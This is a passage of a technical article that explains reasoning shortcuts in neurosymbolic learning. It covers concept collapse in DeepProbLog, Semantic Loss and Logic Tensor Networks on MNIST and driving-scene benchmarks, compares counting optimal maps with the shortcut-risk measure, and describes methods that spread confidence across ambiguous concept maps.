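Marconato and colleagues' confusion matrices, which show how a network reads each digit, suggest a reason. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks read the ten digits as only three different digits. Two of the 36 optimal maps do this. One reads 0 and 5 as 2, 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4, and 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6. The other similarly uses the readings 3, 5 and 7. Both misread all ten digits. A random choice among the 36 would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking one of these two maps, so training seems to favour maps that merge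 many digits. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe such collapse as common in practice.

### Why labels for the 4 and the 9 failed

Concept labels for the 4 and the 9 reduce the count from 36 to one, yet on their own they barely helped. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only networks that minimise the whole training objective, including the loss on the concept labels. These networks did not minimise it. DeepProbLog misclassified the 4 and the 9 although it had labels for them, and Logic Tensor Networks still used a map that uses three digits.

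Training can get stuck there. Under the first of the two collapsed maps, the network reads 4 as 6 and 6 as 4, so it still gets 6 + 4 = 10. If it corrects only its reading of 4, it gets 4 + 4 = 8. To keep all sums right, it has to change its readings of all the even digits together, but training proceeds in small steps.

The tuning made the problem worse. Marconato and colleagues chose the settings mainly by label performance, as is usual in the field. For Logic Tensor Networks, they found that the concept labels interfered with the original objective, so they gave these labels a weight of only 0.01. In theory the weight doesn't change the count, but in practice it affects how strongly training pushes a network out of a collapsed map.

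The Semantic Loss failed in another way. Its network learned to recognize the 4 and the 9 but misclassified most other digits, which fits a concept F1 of about 20%. This method predicts labels with a separate neural layer, which can produce the right sum from concepts that violate the rules. If the predicted concepts had been consistent with the sums, the other digits would have had to be correct too.

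Adding the entropy penalty, which rewards even use of all ten digits, raised concept F1 from 0.1% to 88.0% for DeepProbLog and from 0.2% to 98.6% for Logic Tensor Networks. The count cannot explain this improvement, because the concept labels had already reduced the count to one. The penalty discourages collapse onto a few digits. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, it is about 0.02 for the intended map and 0.53 and 0.58 for the two maps that use only three digits, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even use) to 1 (a single digit). The penalty cannot distinguish the intended map from the one that exchanges even and odd digits, but the labels for 4 and 9 can.

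Reconstruction, by contrast, shows that a remedy can lower the count and still make training harder. In this experiment, one decoder reconstructed both digits, so in theory the penalty leaves four of the 36 maps. In training, concept F1 stayed near zero, and label F1 fell for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

### Fewer optimal maps, worse concepts

MNIST-AddMul shows that a lower count does not always mean better concepts. The network is trained only on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and learns their sums, their products or both.

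| Labels | Optimal maps | DeepProbLog (labels / concepts) | Semantic Loss (labels / concepts) | Logic Tensor Networks (labels / concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2 | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 20 | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 1 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Products allow ten times as many maps as sums, but the networks learned much better concepts from products. The only wrong map for the sums misreads all four digits, whereas half of the 20 maps for the products read every digit correctly except possibly the 2. With the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the best runs never read the 2 correctly, and their F1 of just over 75% is consistent with reading the other three digits correctly. DeepProbLog's best run read only the 0 correctly. Since it predicted every label correctly, it must have swapped 1 and 3.

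In this case, a list of the optimal maps is more useful than their number, because it shows in advance which digit is at risk. But it does not show which map training will reach. If the two maps for the sums were equally likely, about half of the runs would have read the digits correctly, and none did. The wrong map merges 0 and 2, so this may be another case of collapse. (DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not even get all the sums right, so they had not reached either map.)

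Training on both tasks solved the problem for all three methods. So a count of one led to correct concepts here and with complete data, but not in MNIST-EvenOdd when the count depended on labels for two digits.

### Real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA because DeepProbLog guarantees that decisions obey the safety rules. They again measured F1 on labels and concepts.

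| Training | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decisions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Decisions, concept labels and entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A label score of 71% is far from optimal, so the counting theorem does not apply to these networks, and we cannot attribute every wrong concept to shortcuts. The last row gives a better benchmark, since even a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60%. Training on decisions alone therefore loses about 21 points. The confusion matrices again show collapse, with the network assigning a single concept vector to every scene for some decisions.

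Concept labels also lowered the label score, from 71.4% to 68.2%. In theory, matching the concept labels cannot conflict with predicting the right decisions, because the intended map does both. A likely cause is faulty annotation. For many frames in which the car may turn left, the annotations mark as absent the concepts that would permit the turn, so no network that follows the rules can match both the concept labels and the decisions.

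Yang and colleagues later found an average concept accuracy of 58% for DeepProbLog on the same dataset, compared with 77% for a simple version of abductive learning. When a second network, pre-trained to recognise the concepts, chose the corrections, abductive learning reached 85%. These accuracies are not comparable with the F1 scores above. Three of the 21 concepts appear in fewer than 200 of about 22,500 frames, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be more than 99% accurate on them.

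### What the count leaves out

The count gives every wrong map the same weight, however many concepts it gets wrong. Two-bit exclusive or has only one shortcut under shared reading, but that shortcut misreads every bit. A joint network that learns both the sum and the product of two digits has about 1.2 × 10²⁷ optimal maps, but they all identify the right two digits and can only get their order wrong. The task with the larger count is therefore better when all that matters is which digits are in the picture.

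Some confusions also matter more than others. Marconato and colleagues note in the overview that a car may not need to identify the kind of obstacle on the road, but it must not confuse pedestrians with red lights. They describe a similar case in reinforcement learning, where an agent must collect a gem and a pickaxe before it reaches a door. Swapping the two concepts does not affect its reward. Common tasks of this type have an extremely large number of shortcuts, but these only rename concepts, so they do no harm until someone reuses the concepts for another task.

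How often each example occurs affects training but not the count. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits. Under shared reading, the intended map is the only optimal one if all pairs occur, because the label of two equal digits is the digit itself. The count is therefore one, however common each pair is. If all digits are equally common, the label is 9 for 19 of the hundred pairs and 0 for only one, so a network learns to recognise the 9 more easily than the 0. If all labels are equally common instead, the 0 is easier, because the label 0 always means two zeros.

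The theorem also assumes unlimited data. The overview includes a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues on how many examples are enough. It applies to shared reading if the rules give different labels to repetitions of different values, as addition does for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. To bring the share of misread objects below ε, the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε^k, where k is the number of objects per input. For two digits, halving the error takes about four times as much data. If two repeated values have the same label, no amount of data guarantees correct concepts.

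Label noise can make the count meaningless. If one image of a 0 and a 1 is labeled 1 and another is mistakenly labeled 2, no map fits both and the count is zero, although a single error among thousands of examples would hardly affect training.

Mistaken rules are more dangerous because the count can look perfect. Suppose the labels record the parity of three bits, but the rule is written backwards and outputs 1 for an even number of ones. Under shared reading, the only map that fits the labels is the negation, which misreads every bit. A program that derives the labels from the same faulty rule would find that only the identity fits and report a count of one, which would not reveal the mistake.

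### Shortcut risk as an alternative

Under the 2023 definition, a network either has a shortcut or does not, and the definition covers only networks with the highest possible likelihood. Yang and colleagues wanted to measure how severe the problem is, including for imperfect networks. They define

shortcut risk = concept loss − label loss.

The concept loss is the average of −ln p over the training data, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true concept vector. The label loss is the same average, with p as the probability of the correct label. For images of a 0 and a 1, a network that assigns probability one half each to (0, 1) and (1, 0) has a label loss of 0 and a concept loss of ln 2, so its shortcut risk is about 0.69. If it assigns 99% to (0, 1), the risk is about 0.01, and if it assigns all the probability to (1, 0), the risk is infinite.

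They also measure how informative the rules are by the average number of concept vectors that contradict a training label. In digit addition, when all hundred digit pairs are equally common, an average of 93.3 pairs contradict the sum. The maximum would be 99, if every label fit only one pair.

Their first theorem is an impossibility result, which Marconato and colleagues restate in the overview. If the measure is below its maximum and the network can express any function, the shortcut risk has no upper bound, even when the label loss is zero. This is because at least one label fits two or more concept vectors, and the network can put all its probability on a wrong one. Under joint reading, the measure is below its maximum exactly when the count on the training support exceeds one, so the two approaches agree on which tasks are unsafe.

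Yang and colleagues then prove upper bounds for restricted networks. One restriction is smoothing, which requires that the most probable concept vector be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. With C concept vectors, of which F fit a label on average, the expected risk is at most

½ ln F + ln η + ½ ln C.

The bound falls when fewer vectors fit, as expected. But for digit addition with η = 10, the network can never give the correct pair a probability above about 9%. The bound is also loose. With η = 1, the network must give all hundred pairs the same probability, so the risk is 1.81, but the bound is 3.25. A second bound assumes that pre-training keeps the probability of every wrong vector low. With limited data, both bounds gain extra terms, some of which shrink as the number of examples grows.

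The value 1.81 is also the risk of a joint network that spreads its probability evenly over all optimal maps. It connects the two measures because it equals the natural logarithm of the count (4.7 × 10⁷⁸) divided by the number of pairs (100).

A weakness of shortcut risk is that it gives this same value, 1.81, to two very different networks. The first gives all hundred pairs equal probability, so its output carries no information about the digits or their sum. The second spreads its probability only over the pairs with the correct sum, so it gets every label right. The first network's risk is no higher because shortcut risk subtracts the label loss, which is high for that network.

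This also affects the theorem that abductive learning has a lower shortcut risk than methods like DeepProbLog. The theorem compares the risks for the same network, so the concepts and the concept loss are the same, and only the training loss subtracted from it differs. For the network that splits its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0), the risk is 0.69 with DeepProbLog's loss and 0 with the loss of the simplest abductive method. The evidence that abductive learning produces better concepts comes from the experiments, not from the theorem. On the six addition datasets, the simplest abductive method averaged 54% accuracy on individual digits, compared with 21% to 32% for the other three methods, though results varied widely between runs.

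Shortcut risk takes into account that real networks rarely reach an optimum and that errors vary in degree, as well as the frequency of examples and the size of the dataset. Developers can, however, calculate the count before training, from the rules and the combinations in the data, and see which remedies reduce it. Calculating shortcut risk requires the true concepts of each image, which are usually missing. Yang and colleagues could not calculate it directly even in their own experiments and reported concept accuracy instead. Marconato and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and consider a theory that combines them an open problem.

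The count is the more practical of the two measures for choosing a task or an architecture. To judge a trained network, it is better to label a sample of concepts and look at the confusion matrix, since neither measure shows which concepts are wrong.

### Spreading confidence over the optimal maps

When several optimal maps remain and more labels are too expensive, a network's probabilities can at least reflect the ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues call a model shortcut-aware if it is confident about concepts on which the optimal maps agree and uncertain about the others. Under the exclusive-or rule, such a model should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) probability one half each for an image of a 1 and a 0. If it weighted the 36 maps for MNIST-EvenOdd equally, it would give each digit from 4 to 9 probability one sixth for an image of a 4.

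Ordinary training does not achieve this, and networks tend to be confident even about wrong concepts. One remedy, bears, trains 5 to 10 networks and averages their concept predictions. An extra term in the objective pushes the networks towards different maps. Networks tend to collapse, so without this term several could settle on the same three digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right. Another method, NeSyDM, trains a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

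Neither method reduces the number of optimal maps, but users can tell from the uncertainty which concepts to distrust, and annotators can tell which to label first. In the experiments the overview cites, choosing what to label this way required fewer labels than choosing by an ordinary network's uncertainty.
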